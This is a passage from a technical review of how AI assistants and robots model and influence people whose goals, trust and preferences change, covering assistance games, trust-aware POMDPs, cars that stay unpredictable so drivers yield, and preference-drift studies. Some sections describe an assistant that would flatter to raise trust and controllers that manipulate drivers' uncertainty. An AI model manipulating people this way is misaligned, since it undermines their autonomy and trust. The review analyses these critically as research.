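$$p(j) = \alpha\,\hat p(j) + \frac{1-\alpha}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of subtasks left, and $\hat p(j)$ is how often subtask $j$ comes next in simulations of a person who acts fairly sensibly. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how reliably people choose the sensible next subtask. Suppose three subtasks remain, and the login page comes next in 80% of simulations. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the assistant estimates the probability that the person will do the login page next as $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5/3$, or about 57%.

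This model can assign a high probability to the current subtask and still discard that estimate as soon as the person finishes it, because the model allows switches only then. It therefore can't represent someone abandoning a subtask halfway. If the programmer left the login page unfinished to prepare the demo, the assistant would keep counting the earlier work on the page as evidence that the programmer was still building it, as the fixed-goal model does in the tea example.

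Lin and colleagues tested their method with a simulated person in a maze with nine subtasks. The assistant's policy, trained by reinforcement learning, accounted for uncertainty about the person when planning. The pair earned an average reward of 775.2, while the best of three simpler methods earned 768.5. Inferring the person's intentions contributed little to this gain, which seems to have come mostly from better planning. The same policy earned 776.1 when it knew the true subtask and 773.4 when it had no information about it, and even the lower figure beat all the simpler methods when they knew the true subtask. A maze in which a wrong guess about the subtask substantially reduced the reward would be a better test of the two-level model.

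People can also change their plans without changing their goal or finishing a subtask. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who plans only part of the way, carries out that part, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. In one example, a player who wants a blue gem has to turn back for a key to the second door. Under this model, turning back suggests that the player didn't plan far enough ahead, whereas under a switching model it might suggest a change of goal.

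Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant keeps many guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan, and favours those that fit the player's actions. It can recognise a goal even when the player has made it impossible to reach, for instance by using up a key too early. This is useful because people often need help most when their plans fail. The method was more accurate overall than a standard form of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, but the comparison doesn't show how often an apparent change of goal is a change of plan.

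### Preferences that differ from round to round

In all of these models, the assistant has to detect a change from the person's ordinary actions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies repeated assistance games in which the person's preference can be different in every round, but the person can signal it again each time. In round $t$, the person acts on their current preference, $\theta^{(t)}$, and the assistant responds. The assistant then sees their shared reward, a number from 0 to 1.

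Suppose the person wants tea in some rounds and coffee in others, and can either ring a bell or knock on the table. Nobody has agreed what the signals mean. The best arrangement is for the person to use one signal for tea and the other for coffee, and for the assistant to serve the drink signalled. This gets every order right, even if the person's preference changes in every round. The assistant only needs to learn what each signal means, which can stay the same, and doesn't need to predict the next preference.

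Assistance regret measures how much the pair lose by having to learn this:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta^{(t)}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)})$$

The person's policy $\pi_H$ gives a signal for each preference, and the assistant's policy $\pi_A$ gives a response to each signal. The first sum is the total reward from the best pair of policies, chosen with hindsight and kept for all $T$ rounds. The second is what the pair actually earned. With $\alpha = 1$, the regret in the tea and coffee game is the number of wrong orders. With 50 drinks and only two signals, even the best pair could serve at most two of the drinks, so orders for the others would not add to the regret.

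The paper gives learning algorithms for both the person and the assistant under which regret after $T$ rounds grows roughly in proportion to $T^{3/4}$, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the two start with a shared table that translates sequences of the person's actions into policies for the assistant, the rate improves to $T^{1/2}$, and no algorithm can do much better than that. Halving the regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds at the first rate and about four times as many at the second.

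Both results set $\alpha$ to $1-1/e$, or about 0.63, so they compare the pair with only 63% of the best possible total. In the tea and coffee game, where the best pair gets every order right, this guarantees that at least 63% of orders will be right in the long run, compared with 50% for random guessing. A game this small is easy to solve exactly, but the number of possible policy pairs grows exponentially with the size of the game, reaching about 30 billion with ten preferences, five signals and five responses. The paper proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory ($\mathrm{RP} \neq \mathrm{NP}$), no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game.

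The person also has to follow an algorithm. After each round, they work out what a single planner controlling both sides would do, given the preferences so far, and play their half of its plan. This planner rarely changes its policies, so the assistant has time to adapt. Real people are unlikely to follow the algorithm this carefully, and the guarantee doesn't cover those who don't.

The sequence of preferences is also fixed before the game begins, although neither side knows it. A person may want coffee in round six, but they can't want it because the tea in round five was bad. The paper shows fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn when preferences depend on earlier rounds.

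### Goals that form during the work

When people design or write something, what they want often does depend on what they have just seen. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, give the example of someone who asks an AI system for an image of a modern coffee shop. After seeing several images, they realise they want a warm, quiet neighbourhood café instead. Fourati and colleagues call this target emergence, where the target is whatever determines what counts as success. They write it as

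$$G_{t+1} = \Phi_G(\mathcal{H}_t)$$

where $G_t$ is the target at round $t$ and $\mathcal{H}_t$ is everything that has happened so far, including earlier targets, the images, what both sides did, and how the person judged the results. The rule $\Phi_G$ can be random and can depend on the whole history.

The paper distinguishes three kinds of emergence. A target is revealed if the person had it all along but couldn't express it. It is refined if a vague aim becomes more specific, as when a researcher who wants to write a persuasive paper decides that this means being clear and rigorous. It is constituted if the standard itself changes, as when a designer who wanted a minimalist page decides that accessibility matters more. Only the last clearly requires a changing state, because a revealed target is fixed but unknown, and a refined one resembles the developing request in Dai and colleagues'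 model, where the true specification stays the same.

Fourati and colleagues argue that even if an assistant could predict the café and show it straight away, the person might reject it because they have not yet made the comparisons that would lead them to want it. An explanation from the assistant could persuade them, but it would then be helping to form the target. This is a plausible account of some creative work. It also means that the assistant affects what the person ends up wanting, which raises the question of whose wants should count.

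The paper's mathematical argument is less convincing. It uses the example of a target with two possible values that has a 5% chance of flipping in each round. The probability of predicting its whole path over 100 rounds is at most $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Predicting only the final value would be little better than tossing a coin. But these flips are random and don't depend on what the assistant shows the person, so the example is closer to the tea and coffee model than to target emergence. An assistant that watched the person could follow the flips as they happened, without predicting them all in advance.

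The general rule $\Phi_G$ is flexible enough to describe almost any sequence of targets. Fourati and colleagues suggest a more useful test, which they have not run, in which people start with the same aim but see different sequences of proposals. If their final targets differed systematically, it would be hard to argue that the assistant had only uncovered what they already wanted. Even then, the researchers would have to rule out ordinary learning. Someone who saw only expensive designs might settle for one because they didn't know that cheaper ones existed.

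### Old comparisons in training data

Preferences can also drift while developers collect comparisons of a chatbot's responses. If everyone stops wanting tests 60% of the way through, the fitted reward function still favours tests, as in the earlier example. One remedy is to give older comparisons less weight by multiplying each one's contribution to the fit by $\lambda^k$, where $k$ is its age in months and $\lambda$ is less than 1. If the comparisons are spread evenly over ten months and the weight halves every two months, the fitted preference changes from 60% in favour of tests to 77% against them. The drawback, as with a high switching rate in the tea and coffee example, is that random variation has more effect on the result, because the weighted data are only about as informative as five and a half months of equally weighted comparisons. A single discount rate also treats all preferences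 as if they went out of date equally fast. People may change their minds about tests within months, but they will probably still want the code to charge a customer only once.

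## The case for shaping the person's state

People also change because of what an assistant does. The coding assistant's output helped make the programmer more careful on Tuesday and less careful by Thursday, though nobody designed it to do either. Tsoi and colleagues argue that an assistant affects a person's trust, expectations and comfort "regardless of the agent's intent". Even a robot that just waits may gradually lose someone's trust. If the assistant can't avoid affecting the person, the argument goes, it should take those effects into account when it plans.

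Suppose that after Tuesday's mistake the programmer spends 30 minutes checking each fix, up from 5. A good fix alone returns the programmer to 5-minute checks 20% of the time. If the assistant also explains the fix, which takes 5 minutes, the chance rises to 60%. An assistant that treats trust as fixed will never explain a fix, because in its model explaining only adds time. An assistant that models how explanations affect trust expects one to save 0.4 × 25 = 10 minutes on the next fix alone, more than the explanation takes, so it explains. An assistant using the same calculation would flatter the programmer if flattery raised trust by as much, which is one reason the idea is controversial.

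Tian and colleagues' robot teacher plans its actions to influence what a person knows. In the models in this section, the robot plans to influence the person's trust, their beliefs about the robot, and their choice between two ways of doing a task.

### Adding trust to the state

Coadaptive Value Alignment, the framework that Tsoi and colleagues propose, is a POMDP whose state has two parts, $s_t = (e_t, p_t)$. The task state $e_t$ is visible to the assistant, and the person's internal state $p_t$ is hidden. Each part has its own transition rule:

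$$P(e_{t+1} \mid e_t, a_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(p_{t+1} \mid p_t, a_t, e_t, o_t)$$

The second rule says how the person's state responds to the assistant's action $a_t$, given the state of the task and the latest observation $o_t$. The reward has two parts as well:

$$R(e,p,a) = \langle\, r_{task}(e,a),\; r_{sat}(e,p,a) \,\rangle$$

The first part rewards progress on the task, and the second rewards the person's satisfaction with the interaction. The framework doesn't add the two together, so there is usually no single best policy, and someone has to decide how much speed to give up for satisfaction. For example, explaining a fix delays the task a little but may make the programmer more comfortable.

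Tsoi and colleagues describe satisfaction using prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, such as what they expected. Depending on the setting, a designer might reward high trust, accurate expectations or pleasant surprises. These aims can conflict, because an assistant can pleasantly surprise someone only if they expected too little. An assistant rewarded for pleasant surprises could therefore get more reward by keeping expectations low.

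Tsoi and colleagues criticise earlier work for optimising a fixed objective, but their own reward function is "a fixed mapping known to the agent". The reward changes during the work only because the person's state, $p$, changes. That state consists mostly of trust, expectations, surprise, comfort and satisfaction, and doesn't include goals. The task reward, $r_{task}$, doesn't depend on $p$. If the client asked for a demo and the programmer stopped wanting tests, the task reward would still favour tests. The assistant might notice that the programmer was less satisfied, but the model wouldn't represent the new goal. A designer could add the goal to $p$ and make the task reward depend on it, but Tsoi and colleagues leave models of how values drift to future work.

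They do report a small study of whether a robot's behaviour affects what people think of it. Students took turns driving a four-legged Spot robot to a target by remote control, with instructions to drive either competently or incompetently. Observers who didn't know the instructions rated the robot's competence, and their ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. The drivers' own ratings correlated at 0.78, but the drivers knew the instructions. The study supports the claim that people judge a robot by how it moves. But a person drove the robot, so no assistant estimated anyone's state or planned how to change it, and the study doesn't test the framework as a whole.

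Nwankwo, Ellensohn and colleagues (2025), in *SIL*, built a robot that takes spoken or written instructions and keeps two vectors, one for its own understanding of the task and one for its estimate of the person's. Each vector affects the other after every exchange, and the person's changes more when the robot fails, on the assumption that people then rephrase what they want. If the vectors differ too much, the robot stops and offers possible interpretations of the instruction. The robot completed 90.4% of its tasks and reached a "belief alignment" score of about 0.83. But both vectors are inside the robot, so the score measures how well its understanding agrees with its estimate of the person's, which could be wrong.

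### Rewarding the whole interaction

Chen and colleagues go further than a separate score for satisfaction and let the entire reward depend on what has happened so far. The AI's policy should make the expected total $r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$ over an interaction of $T$ steps as large as possible, and the reward at each step is

$$r_t = r^*(x_t,\, h_t,\, m_t \mid \text{history before } t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $h_t$ is what the person does, and $m_t$ is what the AI does. Standard chatbot training scores a response given only the prompt, so the same fix in reply to the same prompt always gets the same score. Under the objective above, a fix without an explanation could score well on Monday and badly on Wednesday because of the double charge in between.

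The objective also counts later effects. A suggestion the programmer likes now may lead them to rely too much on the assistant later. If the assistant admits uncertainty, the programmer may like the response less at first but have better code by the end of the week.

The two proposals are more similar than they appear, because a reward that depends on history becomes an ordinary reward if the state includes the history, and Tsoi and colleagues' $p_t$ can be seen as a short summary of that history. Chen and colleagues don't have to decide in advance what the summary should contain. But their approach requires learning a reward over every possible history, which would probably take far more data than comparing pairs of responses.

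Chen and colleagues also define two partners as complementary when their joint reward is higher than either could earn alone. If a fix is worth 6 when the assistant works alone and 5 when the programmer does, they need to produce one worth more than 6 together. The condition applies to each step separately, so it can miss benefits that arrive later. Reviewing a fix that was already correct adds nothing at that step, but it may teach the programmer enough to catch a bad fix later.

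The paper came out of a workshop in September 2025 with 70 participants, about half from machine learning and half from the social sciences. It argues for a direction of research and doesn't test the objective or say how to obtain $r^*$. The barrier participants named most often was the lack of a good theory of how people and AI systems interact. Robotics researchers have tested narrower theories for about ten years.

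### Robots that insist and then give way

In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017), a person and a robot carry a table through a door. The robot does better if it faces the door, because its sensor can then see the way, but the person may prefer to turn the table round. If they pull in opposite directions, the table doesn't move. The robot has to decide whether to insist or give way, and the better choice depends on how willing the person is to adapt.

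The model gives each person an adaptability $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the person is following plan $m_H$ and sees the robot following plan $m_R$, their next plan is

$$m_H' = \begin{cases} m_R & \text{with probability } \alpha \\ m_H & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha \end{cases}$$

The person's plan can therefore change at any step, including in response to the robot's behaviour. Their adaptability, $\alpha$, is fixed but unknown to the robot. Suppose the robot initially gives equal probability to five values of $\alpha$: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It then expects the person to switch with probability 50%. This falls to 25% after one refusal and 17% after two. The robot learns how adaptable the person is by disagreeing with them, and gives way when insisting no longer seems worthwhile.

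In an online study, the 69 participants were more likely to adapt to this robot than to one that had learned to follow their preference. They also found it more trustworthy than a robot that always insisted, as Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016) had reported when they introduced the model in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model*. In a separate study with 58 people, those who had refused to adapt when carrying the table were less likely to adapt when passing a robot in a corridor. This supports treating adaptability as a lasting trait.

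A third study gives less support to the case for managing trust. Nikolaidis and colleagues expected stubborn participants to trust the robot more as it kept giving way to them, and then to become more willing to adapt. The results from 43 people who carried the table repeatedly didn't support this expectation. An assistant that gives up some speed now to gain trust is relying on that trust to help later, and the researchers found no sign that it did.

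The table stops moving when the partners disagree, so even a robot rewarded only for finishing the task has a reason to take the person into account. That reason disappears when the person steers a robot arm with a joystick, because the robot can ignore the joystick and take the action it rates best. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) therefore added a penalty for disagreement. Reaching the better of two bottles earned 11 points, reaching the other earned 10, and each step of open disagreement subtracted 0.32. Ignoring discounting, the robot could insist on the better bottle for three steps before the penalties outweighed the extra point.

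In the experiment, 51 people used the arm to clear two bottles off a table, three times each. Of the 16 who worked with the adaptive robot, 12 switched to its preferred bottle at least once, and 9 did so on the last attempt. Only 2 of the 17 whose robot followed their wishes changed bottles. Participants rated their trust in the adaptive robot at 3.94 out of 5 on average, significantly higher than for a robot that always went for its preferred bottle, but not significantly different from the robot that followed participants' wishes.

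This is good evidence that a robot can change what people try to do without losing much trust, but not that the people were better off. The experimenters asked each participant which bottle they wanted first and then made the other one the "optimal" goal. The bottles stood symmetrically on the table, so the advantage existed only in the robot's reward function. Participants had also heard beforehand that "the robot has a mind of its own", which may have made them more willing to go along with it.

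### Drivers who stop yielding

Influence that works at first may stop working after many interactions. Sagheb and colleagues tested this with a simulated autonomous car that tried to slow people down. The car chose its moves as if a driver would always give the best response to the next one. In the study, 45 people chose online whether to yield or pass, and 10 others drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Each met the car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. By the end, the online participants passed it more often and the drivers got further along the road. The drivers had practised beforehand until they reached expert scores, so they probably did not improve only by learning to drive the simulator.

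Sagheb and colleagues use "influence" more narrowly than this reference does. They say a robot influences someone only if the person behaves differently and the robot earns more reward as a result. By this definition, a car that made drivers angry without getting anywhere faster would not be influencing them.

Their framework describes the person by a fast state $z$ and a slow state $\phi$:

$$a_H^t = \pi_H(s^t, z^t)$$
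$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t)$$
$$\phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

Here $s$ is the visible situation on the road, and $a_R$ and $a_H$ are the robot's and the person's actions. The fast state could be whether the person is currently driving defensively or aggressively. The slow state contains the rules by which they respond to the robot. These rules can change. For instance, a person who used to slow down when the car merged might start speeding up instead. The robot can't see $z$ or $\phi$, so it keeps a belief about both and plans for how its actions will change them.

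Many earlier methods are special cases of this framework. Some drop $\phi$ and assume the driver can foresee the robot's next moves. Others infer $z$ but keep $\phi$ constant. Sagheb and colleagues let $\phi$ change too, but the rule $g_l$ by which it changes stays fixed. Modeling a driver whose way of adapting changed would require another level, so the framework still has a fixed part, but at a higher level than in earlier methods.

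Planning with the full model takes a lot of computation, so Sagheb and colleagues also tried a shortcut with a drone. People carried blocks across a room while the drone repeatedly crossed their path. One version of the drone got extra reward for keeping people unsure what it was trying to do. In practice, it switched at random between backing off early and backing off only when someone was close. Over 25 crossings with each of 11 people, it spent significantly less time backing off than a version with a fixed rule.

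They then tested the full model with 20 drivers, who met each of three cars 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The car that planned with the full model kept slowing drivers down, while drivers learned to get past the other two. Drivers found this car harder to predict than the others and said they had to change their own behaviour more.

### Twenty merges with the same car

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* starts from this result and examines whether a robot car can keep its influence without losing so much trust. The car begins slightly ahead of a human driver and has to merge into their lane. The driver can make room or speed up and block it. The model represents the driver's belief about the car as $\phi$, which ranges from 0 if they think it is assertive to 1 if they think it will give way. The more they expect it to give way, the more their strategy $z$ favours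 progress over safety.

The car estimates both quantities with a particle filter, which represents a belief as a set of weighted guesses. It keeps 20 guesses about $\phi$, and each of these has its own 50 guesses about $z$. At every step:

1. The guesses drift. Each guess about $\phi$ moves slightly, with a 2% chance of jumping to a random value. Each guess about $z$ moves halfway towards the strategy that fits its $\phi$, plus some noise.
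2. The filter gives more weight to guesses about $z$ that make the driver's last five actions likely under the Boltzmann rule, with recent actions counting most.
3. It gives more weight to guesses about $\phi$ whose strategies explain those actions. When the cars are close, it also favours guesses that match what a driver would probably conclude from how the robot has been merging.

The last step uses the robot's behaviour as evidence of what the driver believes. This helps because the driver's actions depend on $\phi$ only through $z$, but it assumes that the driver was watching and drew the expected conclusion. With real drivers, the filter's estimates came close to the reference values. However, the researchers could not observe the drivers' beliefs, so they obtained the reference values by fitting a similar model to the recordings. That model made the same assumption about what drivers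 conclude, which accounts for some of the agreement.

To plan, the car compares 100 possible sequences of actions, each five seconds long. For each one, it predicts what the driver will do and come to believe, and it rejects plans that are too likely to cause a collision or ruin the merge. It scores the rest partly by their effect on the driver's belief:

$$C_{belief} = \beta\, C_{infl} + (1-\beta)\, C_{trust}$$
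$$C_{infl} = w_e(1-\mathcal{H})^2 + w_d\,\phi^2$$
$$C_{trust} = w_e\,\mathcal{H}^2 + w_d(1-\phi)^2$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the driver's belief, which is 1 when they have no idea whether the car will give way and 0 when they are certain. In the influence cost, the weight on entropy, $w_e$, is 0.8 and the weight on direction, $w_d$, is 0.2. In the trust cost, they are 0.9 and 0.1. The table shows what these settings imply for three beliefs.

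| Driver's belief that the car will give way | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The influence cost is designed to keep the driver unsure what the car will do, while the trust cost is designed to make the car predictable, preferably as one that gives way. The controller uses predictability as a stand-in for trust, which is not a variable in the model. The researchers measured trust only afterwards, with a questionnaire.

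The adaptive controller switches between the two costs from one merge to the next. It uses the influence cost if fewer than 60% of the last five merges succeeded, or if its estimate of $\phi$ is above 0.7, and returns to the trust cost once neither is true.

With 30 simulated drivers and 20 merges each, the trust controller let the driver advance about 1,958 units along the lane, compared with 1,534 for the influence controller. The adaptive controller fell in between. Thirty people then drove 20 merges with each controller, using a steering wheel and pedals, and rated each controller on seven-point scales. The table shows the median ratings.

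| Rating | Trust controller | Adaptive controller | Influence controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Felt comfortable | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Felt tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

People took increasing advantage of the trust controller as they learned that it would give way. They advanced significantly less with the adaptive controller than with the trust controller, and there was no significant difference between the adaptive and influence controllers. Participants also trusted the adaptive controller significantly more than the influence controller. But at least half of them rated their trust in the adaptive controller below the middle of the scale, so switching limited the loss of trust rather than preventing it.

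### Why unpredictability worked

In the simulations, BAIT's designers also tried a car that was predictable but assertive. Drivers advanced about 1,963 units against it, almost the same distance as with the car that tended to give way. The designers conclude that predictability, rather than what the driver expects, determines how much influence the car has.

That conclusion depends on how they programmed the simulated drivers. These drivers became cautious when they were very unsure about the car, and aggressive when they had been fairly sure for six steps, whatever they were sure of. So even a simulated driver who was certain the car would cut in sped up. The rule is based on earlier studies of people, including those by Sagheb and colleagues, but the participants in the BAIT study never met a predictable, assertive car. The influence controller they met was designed to be both less predictable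 and more assertive than the trust controller, and either difference could explain why they gave way.

Sagheb and colleagues' driving study partly tests whether erratic movement keeps drivers from learning to get past a car. One of its three cars had random noise added to its steering and acceleration. Drivers still learned to get past it, and they found it easier to predict than the car with the full model, so erratic movement alone doesn't seem to be enough. People probably need to be unsure about something that matters to their decision, such as whether the car will back off.

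In the driving studies by Sagheb and colleagues, the car and the driver also had conflicting goals, because the car earned reward for slowing the person down and the person earned points for getting ahead. When interests conflict like this, a predictable agent is easier to exploit. The robot arm in the bottle task didn't need to be unpredictable. It insisted openly, most people followed at least once, and they still trusted it.

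The coding assistant's position is more like the robot arm's. If its mistakes were unpredictable, the programmer would have to keep checking every line, which might prevent another double charge. But the programmer and the assistant would both be better off if the programmer knew which kinds of code the assistant tends to get wrong and could check those carefully.

### Practising with partners who adapt

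The models so far give the robot an explicit rule for how people respond. An alternative is to train an AI with partners who respond to it, so that it learns how to influence them. The obvious way is to train two AIs together, but as with self-play, they adapt to each other's habits. In tests in *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), AIs trained together succeeded every time with their own partners but only 18.75% of the time with new ones.

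Biswas and colleagues use a version of Overcooked with three possible salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each player's side of the kitchen, and the players can't talk, so they have to settle on the same recipe by watching each other. The researchers model this as an interactive POMDP, in which the hidden part of the state includes a model of the partner:

$$IS_{i,l} = S \times M_{j,l-1}$$

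Here $S$ contains the possible states of the kitchen, and $M_{j,l-1}$ contains the possible models of partner $j$, each consisting of the partner's beliefs and policy. Those beliefs may be about the first player, but at one level lower. The level-$k$ reasoning that Yu and colleagues adapted has the same kind of hierarchy. It starts with players who ignore their partners, and a level-2 player reasons about a partner who is reasoning about it.

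Solving such a model exactly is impractical, so NestRL approximates it by training players one level at a time. The researchers first write simple level-0 players that don't adapt. They train level-1 players with these partners, then freeze the level-1 players and train a level-2 player with them. No two players learn at the same time, so they can't invent a private code together.

The level-1 players learned to wait and see which salad their partner was making. The level-2 player, whose partners were all waiting, learned to go first without being programmed to lead. It committed to a recipe before its partner in about 80% of games, and when it did, the partner followed 84% of the time. When some partners could make only certain salads, it learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it to see how its partner reacted. *Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) identified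 similar patterns of waiting and taking initiative when people worked with a virtual robot in a simulated rescue task.

The level-2 player succeeded in 82% of games with adaptive partners it hadn't trained with, compared with 63% for the same network trained only with partners that don't adapt. Nested training also raised the average scores of five other systems, one of them from 35% to 92%. The order of training therefore seems to matter more than the network's design.

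Twenty-five people then played with NestRL and with PACE, an earlier system that had trained only with partners that don't adapt. They delivered a dish in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE ($p = 0.024$). Results with NestRL improved over the five games of a round, while those with PACE stayed level. People also found NestRL more adaptive and felt less rushed with it. The study doesn't show how much of the difference came from nested training, because the two systems also differ in design. In the simulations, PACE reached 83% once it had nested training too.

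Players also gave up very little by following NestRL's lead, since any of the three salads counted as a success, whereas people in the bottle task gave up the choice they had made. Biswas and colleagues plan to study partners with hidden goals of their own. They also acknowledge that their model assumes people adapt by reasoning about the AI, though people may adapt for other reasons. For example, a player who switches to the AI's recipe might be following its lead, or might have noticed that the tomatoes were closer.

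## Whether a real change can be told from noise or a richer fixed goal

A player who switches salads because the tomatoes are closer may have wanted whichever salad was quickest from the start. Defenders of fixed objectives can explain almost any apparent change of goal this way. The programmer who stops asking for tests on Wednesday evening could have had the same goal all week, to write careful code unless a client was waiting for a demo. If so, the assistant needs to learn that more detailed goal rather than model how goals change.

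### Rewriting a change as a fixed goal

In their work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues prove that this kind of rewriting is always possible. They start from a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, in which the person's reward function $R_\theta$ depends on a parameter $\theta$ that can change and that the assistant can affect. Suppose someone has settled on a score $U(\xi)$ for every complete history $\xi$ of the interaction. An ordinary decision process with a fixed reward then has exactly the same best policies. To build it:

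1. Replace each state with the whole history so far, $\dot s_t = (s_0,\theta_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,\theta_t)$.
2. Give no reward before the last step.
3. At the last step, give the reward $U(\xi)$.

The proof takes $U$ as given, so it doesn't determine how to weigh Monday's wish for tests against Thursday's. The new state still contains $\theta$, which changes as before, so an assistant that can't see $\theta$ still needs a rule for how it changes. This version of the rewriting therefore saves the assistant no work. It would save work if the goal depended only on things the assistant can see, such as the deadline in the project file, but the theorem can't establish whether this is true of the person.

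Another version of the reply treats the changes as subgoals of a lasting aim. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* shows how easily a method can split one goal into several. Its method divided recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control into a preset number of goals. With the number set to four, the goals were approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making small adjustments. Most people would call these stages of moving an object. The method predicted new recordings better with each goal added, up to the maximum of six, even though the goals beyond four were only brief movements of the gripper. Better predictions therefore don't show that a person had more goals.

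Tian and colleagues expect that robots often won't represent the whole hierarchy of aims and subgoals. If a robot's model includes trays but not why someone wants one, the robot can only represent a switch from one tray to another as a new goal.

### What a more detailed goal costs

Letting the goal depend on history can make the problem much larger. An earlier method for studying mice in a maze with 127 positions tracked pairs of successive positions, giving 16,129 states. Tracking three successive positions would give over two million. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the history. In the problem it studies, one extra number per objective is enough to summarise the past, but a designer can use such a summary only if they know which part of the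 past matters.

The number of possible goals grows even faster. Suppose whether the programmer wants tests could depend on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether a deadline is near. These facts can combine in eight ways, and the programmer might or might not want tests in each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible goals. With five facts, there are 32 combinations and over four billion possible goals. A week of work would cover few of those combinations, so the assistant would have to guess the rest, probably by favouring simple rules. Even unlimited observation may not identify the goal. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) describes inferring rewards that depend on a task's stage from behaviour as "ill-posed", because several rewards can make the same behaviour optimal.

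### Ten meals

Suppose a person chooses healthy food five times, then fast food five times. The table compares four explanations. Each assumes the person picks the food they currently want 90% of the time, except the explanation that they like both equally.

| Explanation | Probability of these ten choices |
|---|---|
| Always wants healthy food | 0.000006 |
| Likes both equally | 0.001 |
| Wanted healthy food, then changed once to fast food | 0.039 |
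| Wants healthy food at work and fast food at home | 0.35 |

The second figure is $0.5^{10}$. The third assumes one change, equally likely after any of the first nine meals, and counts only the correct position, which gives $0.9^{10}/9 \approx 0.039$. Including the other positions raises it to about 0.048, about 50 times the figure for equal liking. Most of this evidence comes from the order of the choices. If the person had alternated between healthy and fast food, those choices would have been about 30 times as probable under equal liking as under a single change. The conclusion also depends on how common the assistant expects changes to be. If it expected only one person in a hundred to change within ten meals, and equal liking were the only alternative, it would put the probability of a change at about one third.

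In the last row, the person ate the first five meals at work and the other five at home. The assistant can use the place to predict when the person will choose fast food, so this explanation doesn't lose a factor of nine for the unknown timing. But the comparison is unfair if someone thought of the rule only after seeing the choices. If the assistant had started with nine equally plausible rules, based on things like the weather or who else was there, the correct one would also contribute 0.039. The assistant can't distinguish a change of taste from a rule about places using these ten meals.

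A later lunch at work could distinguish the two explanations. If the person's taste has changed, they will choose fast food there 90% of the time, but if they are following the rule, they will do so only 10% of the time. One fast food lunch at work therefore multiplies the odds of a change by nine, and two multiply them by 81. If the person now works from home and never goes back, the assistant may never find out which explanation is right, but both predict the same meals at home.

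A goal like "healthy food for five meals, then fast food" is technically fixed, but it predicts the same meals as a change of goal after the fifth meal, so no later meal could distinguish the two. The claim that the goal was fixed all along is testable only if the goal depends on circumstances that can recur.

### Asking the same question again

Asking people the same question twice shows how consistent their answers are when the circumstances stay much the same. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight facts, including the number of dependent children and the years of life a transplant would add. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of three to five sessions, over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order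 of the facts and the patients' positions shuffled to make the repeats hard to recognise. The results cover the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

On average, people changed their answers to the repeated pairs about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. People with fixed views would change their answers about as often if their choices were 80% to 94% reliable. Answers were most stable when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes aren't just noise, because they were more common when people found a choice difficult. But under the Boltzmann rule, reversals are also more common when two options are close, so this pattern is compatible with a fixed preference.

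Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and these models give better evidence of change. Two sessions' models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak ($\rho = -0.12$). Constant noise would also make the models disagree, but the disagreement would not grow with the time between sessions.

AI models trained on the choices also made more errors for people with unstable preferences. Keswani and colleagues compared 153 people who were relatively unstable, in both their answers and their fitted models, with 147 who were stable in both. Neural networks trained on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was 5 points. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also grew with the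 time since training. That suggests their preferences drifted, although their answers may just have become noisier as they got tired.

The choices don't show why people changed. The people with the most stable answers came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, but they might have been tired or might have worked out what mattered to them. An assistant should probably ignore a change caused by tiredness and follow a change in what matters to the person, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons. The repeated pairs could also help, because noise should make two answers differ as often within a session as between sessions, while a lasting change should add differences only between sessions. However, the study's main measure of stability combines differences within and between sessions.

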